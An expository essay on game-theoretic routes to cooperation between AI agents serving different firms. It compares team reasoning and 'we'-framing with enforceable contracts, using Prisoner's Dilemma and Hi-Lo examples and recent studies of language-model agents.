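# "We"-framing and contracts as two routes to cooperation between AI agents

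## The cooperation problem and two kinds of remedy

In game theory, a cooperation problem is a situation in which several agents each choose sensibly for themselves but reach an outcome they all like less than another they could have reached together. Economists and philosophers have developed two broad kinds of remedy. The first changes how an agent reasons. The agent asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?" and then does its share of the answer. The second changes the situation. The agents accept an enforceable agreement, a *contract*, that attaches payments or penalties to their actions, so that even a purely self-interested agent has reason to cooperate. Both ideas began as accounts of human conduct, but they now matter for software too, because agents built on large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) have begun to negotiate, trade and write code for owners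 whose interests differ.

*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. Two firms each send an AI agent to work on a joint software project. Each agent can put in high effort, low effort or none, and a firm whose agent contributes nothing still benefits from the finished product. The project can go badly without either agent malfunctioning, simply because each faithfully serves its own firm. It can also fail when both agents work hard but build parts that do not fit together. Each failure can be modeled as a small two-player game.

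### The Prisoner's Dilemma: a problem of incentives

Suppose the shared code needs upkeep. Each agent either does its share of the work (cooperates, C) or doesn't (defects, D), without knowing what the other has chosen. If neither does, each firm has 1 unit. An agent that does its share leaves its own firm 1 unit worse off, after counting that firm's benefit from the work, and the other firm 2 units better off. In each cell of the table, the first number is the payoff to the firm whose agent picks the row, and the second is the payoff to the firm whose agent picks the column.

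| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used in Karpus and Gold's *Team Reasoning* (2016), a survey of theories of group-minded choice. If the other agent cooperates, the row agent gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other defects, it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases. One action *strictly dominates* another when it gives a higher payoff whatever the others do, and here D strictly dominates C for both agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that each player needs to know only its own payoffs to conclude that it should defect, and nothing about the other's character, plans or intelligence.

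So both defect, and each firm gets 1. This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing only its own choice. An agent that switched to C alone would drop from 1 to 0. It is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. Mutual cooperation is not one, since either agent could move from 2 to 3 by defecting. But mutual cooperation is a *Pareto improvement* on mutual defection, meaning that it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Here both are better off, with 2 instead of 1. Each switch from D to C adds 1 unit to the total, because the other firm gains 2 while the switcher loses 1. This game is a *social dilemma*, meaning that everyone gains if all cooperate, but each has a private reason not to.

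Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, ran the first known experiment on a game of this form in 1950. Albert Tucker came up with the story of two prisoners, each offered freedom for informing on the other, to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. The encyclopedia also gives a version without a crime. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each must decide whether to hand over their cap. If each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2, keeping one's cap while receiving the other brings 3, a swap brings 2, no exchange brings 1, and giving without receiving brings 0. These are the payoffs in the table above. Ordinary trade therefore has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, and traders mostly escape it because they can hold each other to a bargain. Flood and Dresher were studying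 what theorists call "non-cooperative" games, in which players cannot make binding agreements, and the dilemma depends on that restriction.

Trust alone is not enough to produce cooperation in this game. *Assurance* is good reason to believe that the other party will do its part, but even an agent with perfect assurance does best by defecting, which earns it 3 instead of the 2 it would get by cooperating. Karpus and Gold report that the economist Michael Bacharach called this feature double-crossing, because a player who expects the other to act for the team can profit by acting for itself.

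### Hi-Lo: a problem of selection

Now suppose both agents have done their upkeep and must choose between two formats for exchanging data between their parts of the program. If both choose the better format (Hi), each firm gets 2. If both choose the worse one (Lo), each gets 1. If they choose different formats, the parts do not connect and neither firm gets anything.

| | Hi | Lo |
|---|---|---|
| **Hi** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
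| **Lo** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither agent can gain by double-crossing the other, because if one leaves Hi while the other stays there, both payoffs fall from 2 to 0. Hi-Hi is a Nash equilibrium and a Pareto improvement on every other outcome. But Lo-Lo is also a Nash equilibrium, since an agent that expects the other to play Lo does best by playing Lo, so neither action dominates. In a third equilibrium, each agent randomises and plays Hi with probability 1/3, which yields each an average of 2/3, less than either of the other equilibria.

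The course page *What Is Team Reasoning?*, from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, quotes Bacharach's version of the game. Two people each click on A or B. They receive £100 each if both click on A, £1 each if both click on B, and nothing if they click on different letters. Most people find it obvious that they should click on A, but standard game theory has no way to derive that choice. Gold and Colman (2018) explain why in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*. I have a reason to choose A only if I have a reason to expect you to choose it, and you have a reason to choose it only if you have a reason to expect me to. Assuming that we are both rational, and that we both know it, does not break this circle.

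A player cannot justify Hi by assuming that the other player is equally likely to choose Hi or Lo. On that assumption, Hi brings 1 on average and Lo brings a half, so the player would choose Hi. But Gold and Colman point out that the other player can run the same calculation and would then play Hi for certain, which contradicts the assumption. The problem also remains if each agent cares about the other's payoff as well as its own. The two receive the same amount in every cell, so any weighted average of their payoffs gives the same table, with the same two equilibria.

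Almost all experimental subjects choose Hi, but software agents have more trouble with similar problems in practice. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 155 pairs of programming tasks in which two developers, each with their own agent, make separate requests of the same code. In 70 of the pairs, the requests are compatible but the results must share an interface. In a typical failure, a lookup function returns a list to code that requires a dictionary. A single agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 solved 86% of these pairs when it had both requests, while two agents working in parallel, unaware of each other, solved 57%. Neither developer gained from the mismatches, so incentives cannot explain the difference.

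The experiment differs from a pure Hi-Lo game because the agents saw no payoff table and at first did not know they were playing with anyone. But telling an agent that a peer existed made no significant difference, and a message channel recovered only a small part of the loss. Agents read messages late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then failed to build it. Players in a Hi-Lo game need assurance from each other, which is useless in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and these agents were poor at giving it.

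### Changing how agents choose, or changing the game

The *base game* is the interaction before anyone adds a device to it. An *internal* mechanism changes how the agent chooses in the base game but leaves the game itself unchanged. The main example is *team reasoning*, in which the agent works out which combination of actions is best for the group and does its part. This means choosing C in the Prisoner's Dilemma (if the group's measure is total payoff) and Hi in Hi-Lo. *"We"-framing*, which presents a decision as one for the group, is a way to prompt team reasoning, though it may prompt something else. A *prosocial payoff* is also internal, but the agent still decides as an individual and puts some weight, λ, on total welfare.

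An *external* mechanism changes the game but not how the agents choose. Suppose an enforcer takes 2 units from any firm whose agent defects. Against a cooperator, defecting then brings 1 and cooperating brings 2; against a defector, defecting brings −1 and cooperating brings 0. Cooperation is now the dominant action, so an agent that still picks the highest payoff will cooperate. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes a family of such mechanisms for AI agents, including contracts, that all make cooperation stable without changing the agents' goals.

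This distinction holds if payoffs represent what each firm actually receives, because a fine changes those amounts and coming to care about the other firm does not. Game theorists, however, usually take payoffs to represent everything an agent cares about. Under that definition, an agent that comes to care about the other firm is playing a different game, just as it would be under a fine, and the distinction disappears.

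Two tests help to show which kind of remedy a device is. Both are best run on the Prisoner's Dilemma, because in Hi-Lo even an announcement alone ("use the better format") can be enough for selfish agents to coordinate without an enforcer.

The first test is whether the device still works on a purely selfish agent, one that counts only its own side's payoff and takes whichever action it expects to bring the most. The fine works on such an agent, but "we"-framing does not, because the agent defects even though it can see that mutual cooperation is best for the pair. Experimenters can approximate this test by instructing a model to act selfishly. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares cooperation devices across several language models, told every model to maximise its own points.

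The other test is whether the device still works when nobody enforces it. If both agents know that nobody will enforce the fine, the payoffs return to 3 and 0, and the selfish agent defects again. An agent that cooperates because it reasons as a member of a team did not rely on enforcement, so it still has its reason to cooperate, although on some versions of the theory it will still want assurance that the other agent reasons the same way.

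A contract can work between selfish agents but needs outside enforcement, whereas team reasoning needs no enforcement but doesn't work between selfish agents. Some devices work between selfish agents without outside enforcement. For example, if the same two agents meet repeatedly with no known last round, a selfish agent may cooperate today to keep the other's cooperation tomorrow, and the players do any necessary punishing themselves. Repetition is still an external remedy because it changes the consequences of each action. Remedies are classified as internal or external by how selfish agents respond to them, while the enforcement test identifies what else has to be in place.

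The two games are also connected. Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition and contracts, along with two other devices, can each make mutual cooperation an equilibrium among selfish agents. They also note that it remains an equilibrium for everyone to reject the contract and defect, since an agent gains nothing by accepting a contract that the other will refuse. An external device can therefore solve the incentive problem but still leave agents with the problem of selecting between equilibria.

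### Who can change what

Between people, the choice between these remedies is partly theoretical, because nobody can rewrite a business partner's way of thinking. But a developer can use training and standing instructions to shape how an AI agent reasons, and could in principle build one that asks what "we" should do. The developer of one firm's agent doesn't control the other firm's agent, however, and an agent that cooperates alone gets a payoff of 0. A company whose model powers both agents is in a better position, at least until one of the firms adds its own instructions.

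The operator of a platform where agents from many sources meet is in the opposite position. It can set rules, record actions and hold deposits, but, as Tewolde observes, it may have little control over the agents' goals. It cannot assume that every agent has received the same moral instruction, or that an instruction to give up payoff will hold under stronger pressure to perform. It also cannot count on good behaviour by default, since Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models almost always defect in one-shot dilemmas when no cooperation device is in place. These limits favour external remedies.

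Huang and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the software project. A contract can rule out contributing nothing, because anyone can check whether an agent has delivered code, but it cannot easily rule out low effort. Its terms can depend only on what is *verifiable*, meaning what the enforcer can observe, and careless work may look much like careful work until long after payment. Where a contract cannot enforce cooperation, they argue, it has to come from the agents' own concern for others. This argument is stronger when the enforcer can observe less of what matters. For code, the enforcer can probably observe some of it.

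Why agents cooperate matters even when they already do. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) distinguish how much agents want to cooperate from whether they have the conditions that make cooperation possible, such as communication, reputation systems or means of commitment. Either can produce the same behavior. In their example, an agent helps a copy of itself, either out of concern for the group or because copies happen to share its goals. If the copy's reward were opposed to its own, the agent should keep helping in the first case but stop in the second. One experiment they propose is to vary whether the other party will ever learn of the agent's decision and test whether cooperation drops when it won't.

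They also caution that today's models do not have very stable dispositions in this area, and that changing how the task is framed or which role is suggested can change their behaviour dramatically. For the two firms, this means that one sentence in an agent's instructions may be enough to make it treat the project as a shared one, but another may be enough to undo that effect.

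## Team reasoning: deciding as "we"

An agent that sees a project as shared still has to work out what to do. *Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) sets out the steps of this reasoning as numbered premises and a conclusion, which shows exactly what the agent has to assume.

### The argument and its premises

Let S be the group of agents playing the game, and let U be a number that measures how good an outcome is for that group. A *profile* is a list of actions, one for each member. A member of the group can then argue:

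1. I am a member of S.
2. All members of S identify with S, and this is common knowledge among them.
3. All of them want U to be as high as possible, and this is common knowledge too.
4. Profile A gives a higher U than any other profile, which is also common knowledge.

So I should do my part of A.

In this theory, an agent *identifies* with a group when it thinks of the group as a single agent with one objective. Something is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without limit.

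In Hi-Lo, both firms receive the same amount in every cell, so U can be that amount. The best profile is Hi-Hi, and each agent's part of it is Hi. The agent reaches this conclusion without first predicting the other's choice, so it avoids the circularity of ordinary reasoning. It then gains assurance about the other's choice, because the same premises hold for the other agent, which can draw the same conclusion.

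In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let U be the total payoff, which is 4 if both agents cooperate, 3 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Mutual cooperation maximizes U, so each agent should cooperate.

But the agent can still argue that defecting gives it a higher payoff whatever the other does. Both arguments look sound, yet they lead to opposite actions. Gold and Sugden reply that nobody can hold the premises of both at once, because in one the reasoner is an agent by itself, with its own payoff as the objective, while in the other the pair is the agent. Both arguments have the same form, since the four premises reduce to ordinary individual reasoning when S contains only the reasoner.

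Premise 4 requires a single best profile, which some games lack. Karpus and Radzvilas (2017), in *Team Reasoning and a Measure of Mutual Advantage in Games*, discuss a larger Hi-Lo game in which two of the options pay each player 10 for a match and a third pays 9. If the players cannot tell the two better options apart, they will match on them only half the time, for an average of 5. They may therefore do better to choose the 9, which is unique. But if someone puts a star beside one of the 10s, the star could guide them just as well, and each player has to guess which clue the other will follow. Team reasoning can rule out some options and still leave the players with a coordination problem.

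### Why altruism is not enough

One might suspect that team reasoning is only unselfishness under a grander name. The way to find out is to make the agents unselfish, leave everything else alone, and see what they do. Give each agent a prosocial payoff, equal to its own payoff plus λ times total welfare (the sum of the two firms' payoffs), with λ at zero or more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this comes to:

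| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 + 4λ | 3λ |
| **Defect** | 3 + 3λ | 1 + 2λ |

In both columns, cooperating is better once λ exceeds 1. Cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the total by 1, so it is worthwhile if a unit of total welfare counts for more than an extra unit of the agent's own payoff. Cooperation is then the dominant action, and the agents don't need team reasoning to choose it.

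In Hi-Lo, the same formula only multiplies every payoff by (1 + 2λ), so both equilibria remain at every λ. Even with λ = 1000, an agent does best by choosing Lo if it expects the other to choose Lo, whereas a team reasoner chooses Hi.

Other refinements of individual motives also fail to rule out Lo. Gold and Sugden consider players who dislike inequality, but the two players' payoffs are equal in every outcome of Hi-Lo. They also consider players who want to return kindness for kindness. When both play Lo, each is already doing the other as much good as it can, given the other's choice, so neither has a reason to switch to Hi.

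Even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, altruism succeeds only when the payoffs are suitable. In an example of Gold and Sugden's, each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the defector gets 10. An altruist facing a cooperator should cooperate once λ exceeds 1/3. Facing a defector, it should defect at any λ, because cooperating would lower its own payoff from 6 to 0 and the total from 12 to 10. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium however much the players care about each other. Gold and Sugden note that if both players care only about the average payoff, they are in a version of Hi-Lo, with 8 for mutual cooperation, 6 for mutual defection and 5 for anything else. Altruism has then removed the incentive to defect against a cooperator, but the players still have to select between two equilibria.

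Bacharach used the term *benefactors* for players who have taken on the team's goal but still choose individually. Gold (2014), in *Team reasoning and cooperation*, reports Bacharach's proof that the best team plan is always an equilibrium among benefactors, but that there can be other equilibria, in which they can get stuck.

The game theorist Ken Binmore writes that it takes "a wrong analysis of the wrong game" to conclude that a rational player can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. He takes payoffs to include everything that moves a player, so anyone who cooperates must have had different payoffs. Gold and Sugden accept most of this, but they take payoffs to record what a player is trying to achieve *if it takes itself to be a separate agent*. They agree that defecting is the only rational choice for such a player. A player that sees itself as part of a pair has a different objective,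 and Binmore's argument doesn't apply to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, this could look like a dispute about the word "payoff". Hi-Lo is harder for Binmore's side, because the players already want the same thing and rewriting their payoffs in any of these ways doesn't determine which equilibrium they should choose.

Binmore's warning still matters to anyone watching agents cooperate. Karpus and Radzvilas imagine two people playing a Prisoner's Dilemma for money. The first cares only about the other player's winnings. The second cares about their own winnings but regards any unequal split as no better than getting nothing. Both will cooperate for individual reasons, but an observer who knew only the sums of money could easily mistake them for a team.

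### What counts as best for the group

The four premises don't specify U. Many papers on team reasoning use the sum or the average of the players' payoffs, which always give the same ranking. Bacharach required only that the group prefer one outcome to another if it is a Pareto improvement, and left the rest to be discovered by experiment. This condition ranks Hi-Hi above Lo-Lo, but it doesn't determine how to weigh one member's gain against another's loss.

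Karpus and Gold change one payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that the row player gets 5 instead of 3 for defecting while the column player cooperates.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two agents' payoffs add up to 4 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 3 if only the row agent cooperates and 5 if only the column agent does. If the group's goal is to maximize the sum, the best profile is for the row agent to defect and the column agent to cooperate. To do its part for the team, the column agent would have to cooperate knowing that the row agent would defect, and leave its own firm with nothing.

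This might be sensible if the team's members could divide the 5 afterwards, but Karpus and Radzvilas rule that out, because sharing would then have to be one of the actions in the game. Bacharach was willing to allow sacrifice without compensation. According to Gold, he thought that identifying with a group could help to explain why members of nationalist movements are ready to die for the cause. That is plausible as a description of some human behaviour, but uncompensated sacrifice is hard to defend as a goal for an agent that one firm has sent to deal with another.

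Robert Sugden sees team reasoning as cooperation for mutual advantage and would exclude such cases. His test begins with each player's *maximin* payoff, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In both versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 1, because a defector never gets less. An outcome is mutually beneficial if it gives every player more than its maximin payoff and if achieving this requires every player's participation. Mutual cooperation, which gives each player 2, meets both conditions, but the outcome with the highest sum fails the first because the column player gets 0.

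Sugden's criterion gives this protection but does not select between Hi-Hi and Lo-Lo in Hi-Lo. A player that doesn't randomise cannot guarantee itself more than 0, so its maximin payoff is 0 and both outcomes pass the test. The team's aim then depends on which outcome the players have reason to expect each other to seek, and that was the original difficulty.

Karpus and Radzvilas try to repair this by measuring *how much* mutual advantage an outcome brings. For each player i, they calculate

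advantage to i = (payoff to i − reference payoff of i) / (best payoff of i − reference payoff of i).

The best payoff is the highest a player could get in the game. The reference payoff is a baseline, which in the main examples is the lowest payoff the player could end up with if everyone reasoned individually. The mutual advantage of an outcome is the smallest of the players' advantages, because anything above that is not shared by every player. The team chooses the outcome with the largest mutual advantage, provided nobody gets less than their maximin payoff.

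In Hi-Lo the baseline is 0 and the best payoff is 2, so Hi-Hi scores 1 and Lo-Lo scores 1/2. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma the baseline is 1 and the best payoff is 3, so mutual cooperation scores 1/2 and mutual defection scores 0. In the changed version, the row player's best payoff is 5, so mutual cooperation is worth 1/4 to the row player and 1/2 to the column player, and scores 1/4. This is still higher than the scores for mutual defection (0) and the column player's sacrifice (−1/2).

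| Goal of the group | Hi-Lo | Prisoner's Dilemma | Version with the 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum or average | Hi-Hi | Both cooperate | Row defects, column cooperates |
| Sugden's test | Hi-Hi and Lo-Lo both pass | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| Karpus and Radzvilas | Hi-Hi | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |

Karpus and Radzvilas state that their measure selects mutual cooperation in every version of the dilemma they discuss. That is true if the players cannot randomise, but if they can, the formula gives a slightly different answer for the version with the 5. If the column player cooperates and the row player defects one time in seven, the row player expects 17/7 and the column player 12/7. The advantage to each is then 5/14, or about 0.36, which is more than 1/4. The column player gives up a little but still expects well above the 1 it could guarantee itself.

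Karpus and Radzvilas's fractions also appeal to theorists because they stay the same when a player's payoffs are all multiplied by a positive number or increased by a constant. In standard utility theory, these changes don't affect what the payoffs mean, since they express only that player's own preferences. But they can change which outcome has the highest total. If we multiply the row player's payoffs in the original Prisoner's Dilemma by 3 and add 1 to each of the column player's, mutual cooperation totals 9 and the row player's lone defection totals 10. The preferences are the same, but the highest total now comes from sacrificing the column player instead of from mutual cooperation. The sum doesn't have this problem if payoffs are amounts of money and a dollar matters equally to both firms, although maximizing it can still sacrifice one firm to the other.

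However, the theory does not fix the baseline, and fairness between the players depends heavily on that choice. In one of their games, the row player can guarantee itself 9. One outcome gives the row player 9 and the column player 10, and another gives them 10 and 1. With a baseline of 0 for both players, the first outcome scores 0.9 and the second 0.1. If the baseline is instead what each player can guarantee itself, the first outcome scores 0 because the row player gains nothing over its baseline. The second then scores higher, although it gives the row player only 1 more than the first and the column player 9 less.

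### What makes an agent reason as "we"

Premise 2 requires every member to identify with the group, and theorists disagree about how that comes about.

Bacharach thinks players do not choose whether to see a game as a problem for "me" or for "us", just as people do not choose whether they first see a duck or a rabbit in the well-known ambiguous drawing. Some features of a game make the "we" frame more likely. The most important is that the players could end up in an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than some other outcome, as in both Hi-Lo and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The chance of being double-crossed, which of the two games only the Prisoner's Dilemma has, makes the "we" frame less likely. Bacharach therefore expected nearly everyone to think as "we" in Hi-Lo but only some people to do so in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which fits the roughly even split between cooperation and defection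 in one-shot experiments. Players can also influence one another's frames. In notes for a chapter he did not live to write, Bacharach gives the example that asking "Would you like to dance?" can make two people see something they might do together.

Sugden agrees that a player must first see the problem as one for the group, but he thinks the player then chooses whether to endorse team reasoning. Those who endorse it act on it only if they have reason to believe that the others endorse it too. Gold and Sugden compare this to a treaty that comes into force once enough countries have ratified it. A country that ratifies commits itself at once, but need not act until enough others have joined. In the same way, an agent can sincerely endorse team reasoning and still defect against a stranger, because it accepts U as the group's objective without feeling bound to pursue it alone.

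The assurance might come from a public promise or from experience. If people in a town generally give directions to strangers who ask, each of them has some evidence that the others accept the practice as a joint one. Sugden (2003), in *The logic of team reasoning*, argues that players can have such assurance even if none of them has an obligation to reason as a team. A player who is certain that everyone else will cooperate can still decline to take part.

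The philosopher Susan Hurley goes further than both and argues that rationality includes choosing well, in light of one's goals, whether to act alone or as part of a group. She argues that if an individual recognises that its group could bring about results the individual prefers to anything it could achieve alone, it should act as part of the group.

The three positions suggest different ways to get more cooperation. If Bacharach is right, the developer of a firm's agent should consider how the agent's instructions describe the project. On Sugden's view, the agent also needs reason to trust the other firm's agent. On Hurley's, it would be enough to show a capable reasoner what the group could achieve. The evidence on how "we"-framing affects people and language models is mostly relevant to Bacharach's position.

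Sugden's appeal to assurance raises a difficulty. Roth (2014), in *Team reasoning and shared intention*, asks what entitles a team reasoner to believe that the others are team reasoners too. Suppose that in Hi-Lo I have good evidence that you will choose Hi. Then I should choose Hi for purely individual reasons, and I don't need team reasoning. Roth concludes that if team reasoning is to be distinct from individual reasoning, the belief must be rational without resting on evidence in the ordinary way. A designer of software agents would probably not want to rely on such a strange kind of belief. The difficulty is less serious in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where evidence that you will cooperate gives a selfish agent no reason to do the same, so an agent of Sugden's kind needs team reasoning as well as assurance.

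### Is it rational to join the group?

If an agent identifies with a group and knows what is best for the group, doing its part is a means to its end. Ordinary means-end reasoning cannot show whether it was rational to identify with the group in the first place, because such reasoning starts from who the agent is and what the agent wants. Karpus and Gold quote Nicholas Bardsley's remark that someone who wonders "should I ask what I should do, or what we should do?" has already asked the question as an individual.

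Hurley's proposal has a problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is the dominant action for an individual. If my own goals decide which unit I should act in, they seem to tell me to leave the group as soon as it is time to act. Her argument works much better in Hi-Lo, where leaving brings no gain. Karpus and Gold add that once we admit that groups can be agents, it is no longer clear why the individual's goals should decide which unit acts.

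One way round this is to say that the right goal does not depend on who is acting. Donald Regan's *cooperative utilitarianism* tells everyone to pursue the best overall consequences together with whoever else is willing to cooperate. Because the goal is fixed first, it determines which unit to act in. But the goal comes from morality, and most theorists of team reasoning wanted a theory of rational choice. David Gauthier, who had argued for decades that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can be rational, faced the same obstacle. In 2013 he proposed that rational players should seek outcomes that are efficient and share the gains of cooperation fairly, but by his own account he had not yet managed to connect this proposal with rationality.

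Bacharach thought at least the last step needed no further defence. If I believe we should each pass on the left, I must also believe I should pass on the left. The inference is convincing for two people in a corridor, but less so when the other person may not do their part, because "we should both cooperate" does not obviously imply "I should cooperate even if you defect."

Gold replies instead that individual rationality has the same gap. A person acts at particular moments, and what suits them at one moment may not suit them over a lifetime, so a theory must explain why today's self should carry out a plan that mostly benefits later selves. Decision theorists usually assume that the person is one agent and that the self at each moment should do its part. If they may assume that about a person, Gold argues, a theory of teams is no worse off for assuming the same about a team. This is a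 fair point against anyone who thinks that only team reasoning has something to explain, but it doesn't show that an agent ought to join a team. The parallel is also imperfect, because a person's later selves have to live with what the earlier ones did, whereas the defecting firm can take its payoff of 3 and leave.

Team reasoning is rational only for a player who identifies with the group. Bacharach and Sugden both accept this, and neither claims that a player who reasons individually is mistaken about how to reach its goals. A developer can build a software agent that identifies with the group, but the firm that commissions the agent must still decide whether it wants one that does, since a selfish agent would earn it more.

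### Cooperating when the other agent may not

Common knowledge that everybody identifies with the group is a strong assumption when two agents come from different developers. Bacharach's *circumspect* team reasoning does not require it. Each player is a team reasoner with probability ω (omega), independently of the other, and otherwise reasons individually and defects. A team reasoner knows ω but not whether the other player is one too. It chooses the plan that would be best for the group if every team reasoner followed it, allowing for the chance that some members are not team reasoners.

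The table gives the totals when a group aims to maximize the sum of its members' payoffs and plans to cooperate. It covers the standard Prisoner's Dilemma and a harsher version in which a lone cooperator gets −2 instead of 0.

| Team reasoners | Probability | Total in the standard game | Total in the harsher game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | ω² | 4 | 4 |
| One | 2ω(1 − ω) | 3 | 1 |
| Neither | (1 − ω)² | 2 | 2 |

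In the standard game, the expected total is 2 + 2ω if the plan is for each agent to cooperate when it is a team reasoner, and 2 if the plan is for both to defect. The team should therefore cooperate at any ω above zero. A plan for only one agent to cooperate when it is a team reasoner gives 2 + ω, which is never the best.

The result can be much worse for the team reasoner's own firm. A cooperator gets 2 with probability ω and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 2ω. If ω is below one half, this is less than the 1 that each firm would get if everyone defected. At ω = 0.2, a cooperator's expected payoff is 0.4, while that of an individual reasoner, which defects, is 1.4. The expected total is 2.4, compared with 2 if everyone defected, but individual reasoners get the entire gain and some of what team reasoners would have received under universal defection.

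In the harsher game, a lone cooperator lowers its own firm's payoff by 3 and raises the other firm's by only 2, so the group is worse off. The expected total is now 2 − 2ω + 4ω², which is greater than 2 only if ω exceeds one half. Below that, defecting is better for the team. Gold gives a general formula for the threshold. The group's payoffs are scaled so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0, and f is the value of an outcome with one cooperator. If f is negative, the team should cooperate when ω is at least 2f/(2f − 1). In the harsher game f is −1/2, so the threshold is one half.

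Even above that threshold, cooperating for the team's benefit may leave a member worse off. A cooperator in the harsher game expects 4ω − 2, which exceeds the payoff of 1 from mutual defection only if ω is greater than three quarters. When ω is between one half and three quarters, a sum-maximising team tells its members to cooperate although each would expect more if everyone defected.

Sugden's team reasoners do not take this risk. They cooperate only if they have reason to believe that the other player will too, so they defect in both games when ω is low. Sugden and Bacharach disagree partly about what the theory is for. Bacharach wanted to explain why people in experiments sometimes cooperate when the other player defects, an outcome Sugden's players should not expect. Sugden thinks team reasoning should deliver mutual advantage, which rules out cooperation that leaves the cooperator worse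 off.

Circumspect reasoning also depends on an accurate estimate of ω. Bacharach supposed that when people see a problem as "ours", they gain at the same time some sense of how likely others are to see it that way. A software agent that meets an unfamiliar agent may have no such sense, or a misleading one. If two agents in the harsher game believe that ω is 0.6 when it is really 0.3, they will follow the plan to cooperate, and the expected total will be 1.76, which is lower than if the group had no team reasoners.

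It is also unclear whether team reasoners would last in a population where successful types spread. In the standard game with randomly chosen partners, a cooperator's expected payoff is 1 lower than a defector's, whatever ω is. Noichl and Marx (2023), in *Simulation of Group Agency*, review earlier models of this kind and find conflicting results. Team reasoning dies out in the Prisoner's Dilemma in one model but survives in another with a slightly different set-up. In their own simulation, 100 agents are placed on a grid, and the team reasoners use Bacharach's circumspect method with the average payoff as the team's goal. Team reasoning persists under favourable conditions, such as when a large share of the games are coordination games, but its success is sensitive to how many individual reasoners there are and how capable they are.

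## Contracts: changing what each action pays

A team reasoner that meets an individual reasoner in the Prisoner's Dilemma does badly, and reasoning differently helps it little. A contract instead changes the other party's payoffs, so neither agent needs to know how the other thinks. Economists usually trace the idea to Ronald Coase, who illustrated it with the example of straying cattle.

### Coase's bargain

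Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, imagines a cattle-raiser whose steers wander onto a neighbouring farm. Two steers destroy $3 of crops a year and three destroy $6. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for the damage, the third steer costs an extra $3. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer would pay up to $3 a year to keep the herd at two, so a cattle-raiser who adds the third steer gives up $3. The third steer costs its owner $3 in either case, so the law changes who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

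The parties can also bargain over the farmer's actions. Suppose a field yields $12 of crops and costs $10 to cultivate, and the herd destroys $3 of the crop, which the cattle-raiser must pay for. The farmer gains $2 by cultivating the field, and the cattle-raiser loses $3. If the cattle-raiser pays the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave the field empty, both are better off.

The usual version of the resulting "Coase theorem" says that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an *efficient* outcome, one with no Pareto improvement left. George Stigler, Coase's colleague at Chicago, named the theorem. Medema (2020) reviews sixty years of debate and finds that economists still disagree about how to state it and whether it applies to real problems.

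Coase himself called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find someone to deal with, make their terms known, negotiate, draw up the contract and check that the other side keeps to it. For two software agents that have already met, contracting has five stages, and it can fail at any of them. One party proposes terms, each party accepts or refuses them, the agents act, someone verifies what they did, and an enforcer collects any payment due.

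### How large the payment must be

Suppose the two firms agree that if exactly one agent defects, its firm pays an amount t to the other firm. The Prisoner's Dilemma becomes:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | t, 3 − t |
| **D** | 3 − t, t | 1, 1 |

An agent facing a cooperator gets 2 for cooperating and 3 − t for defecting. An agent facing a defector gets t for cooperating and 1 for defecting. If the transfer t is greater than 1, cooperating is better in both cases, so it is the dominant action. When both agents cooperate, no money changes hands.

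The transfer has an advantage over a fine paid to the enforcer because it compensates the cooperator. At t = 1.5, an agent that cooperates alone earns its firm 1.5 instead of 0. The agent therefore doesn't have to trust that the other will cooperate, though it does have to trust the enforcer to collect the transfer.

The enforcer may not notice every defection. If it detects a lone defector with probability q, the defector expects to pay qt, so the transfer t must exceed 1/q. That means a transfer above 2 if the enforcer catches half of all defections, and above 10 if it catches a tenth. A large enough transfer will be more than the defecting firm can pay. If the firm can lose no more than the 3 it earned by defecting, the contract works only when q is above 1/3. A deposit paid in advance allows a larger transfer, so the contract can work with a lower rate of detection.

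False accusations raise the required transfer further. Suppose the enforcer flags each defector with probability q and each cooperator with probability p, and a flagged firm pays t to an unflagged one. Defecting then raises a firm's expected payment by (q − p)t, so t must exceed 1/(q − p) to deter defection. With q = 0.5 and p = 0.3, the transfer must exceed 5, compared with 2 when the enforcer makes no false accusations. If the enforcer can't distinguish careless work from careful work, q equals p and no transfer can deter defection.

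Contracts also cost money to write and police. If each firm pays c, it earns 2 − c when both cooperate under the contract, compared with 1 when both defect without it. The contract is worth signing only if c is less than 1. Coase states this condition more generally, saying that parties will rearrange their rights only when doing so raises the value of production by more than it costs.

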